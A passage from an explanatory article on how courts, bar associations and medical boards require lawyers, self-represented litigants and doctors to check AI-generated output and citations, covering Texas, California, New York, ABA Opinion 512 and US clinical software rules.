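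The Texas rule would apply whether or not the signer used AI. Some courts instead require lawyers to disclose AI use. JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* mentions another federal district in Texas where lawyers must certify their use of generative AI on the first page of a brief. One of the lawyers Cheong and colleagues interviewed called disclosure orders vague and unenforceable because people disagree about whether generative AI includes tools like autocorrect. A judge also can't tell from a disclosure whether anyone read the cases.

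California's proposal would change the commentary on lawyers' rules of professional conduct, so it would not bind people who represent themselves. The first version would have required lawyers to check everything an AI tool produces, according to LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026). The bar revised the text after public comments. The June version, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), would have lawyers use professional judgment about AI output in general, but it keeps a firm duty to verify that authorities cited in papers for clients or courts exist and are accurate. For court filings, lawyers would also have to ensure that no authority is "misstated, or taken out of context", which covers the errors that the public defenders described.

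The State Bar of California's AI amendments are not in force. Its *Public Comment* page lists them as open for comments until 12 January 2027. A separate California rule, in effect since September 2025, covers the courts' own use of generative AI and requires them to adopt policies that address invented output.

### How much checking is enough

The American Bar Association, the main national lawyers' organisation, is more flexible. Under its Formal Opinion 512 from 2024, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and lawyers may check less if earlier tests give them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. This is similar to checking only the four claims that matter.

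Williams objects that lawyers don't have the evidence to make that judgment. They would need to know how often a tool fails at a given task, how serious the failures are and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Existing studies measure only how often tools fail, and only for particular tools at particular times. New York's bar association has acknowledged that independent benchmarks are lacking, but it still tells lawyers in its guidelines to vet tools for reliability.

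The objection is weaker for citations than for legal AI in general. Williams accepts that citation checking is a well-defined task with good software for it, and a lawyer can open every case cited in a brief without knowing the tool's error rate. The objection is stronger for omissions, because checking the citations cannot reveal what was left out.

These duties are also harder for some people to meet than for others. New York's court system has published a model rule, in effect since June 2026, that individual judges can adopt. Under it, a tenant who uses a chatbot to answer an eviction claim must understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations" and make sure the filing contains no fabricated material, just as a lawyer must. The tenant may have turned to the chatbot because they could not do this work themselves, but a judge has good reason to require it, because an invented case wastes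 the court's time whoever files it.

### What doctors have to do

Doctors have similar responsibilities but do not usually certify their sources to anyone. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license American doctors. Its 2024 guidance on AI holds doctors responsible for how they respond to an AI system's recommendations and expects them to be able to explain why they followed one. A doctor who prescribes the wrong dose of tarvolin therefore cannot simply blame the software. But the guidance does not require doctors to open every citation, and a wrong citation in an AI answer, unlike one in a court filing, seldom leaves a public record.

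American law also gives developers of medical software a reason to show their sources. Since 2016, it has exempted some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software. A list of citations can help meet that condition, although a doctor with only two minutes may not be able to review them. The exemption does not cover software for patients.
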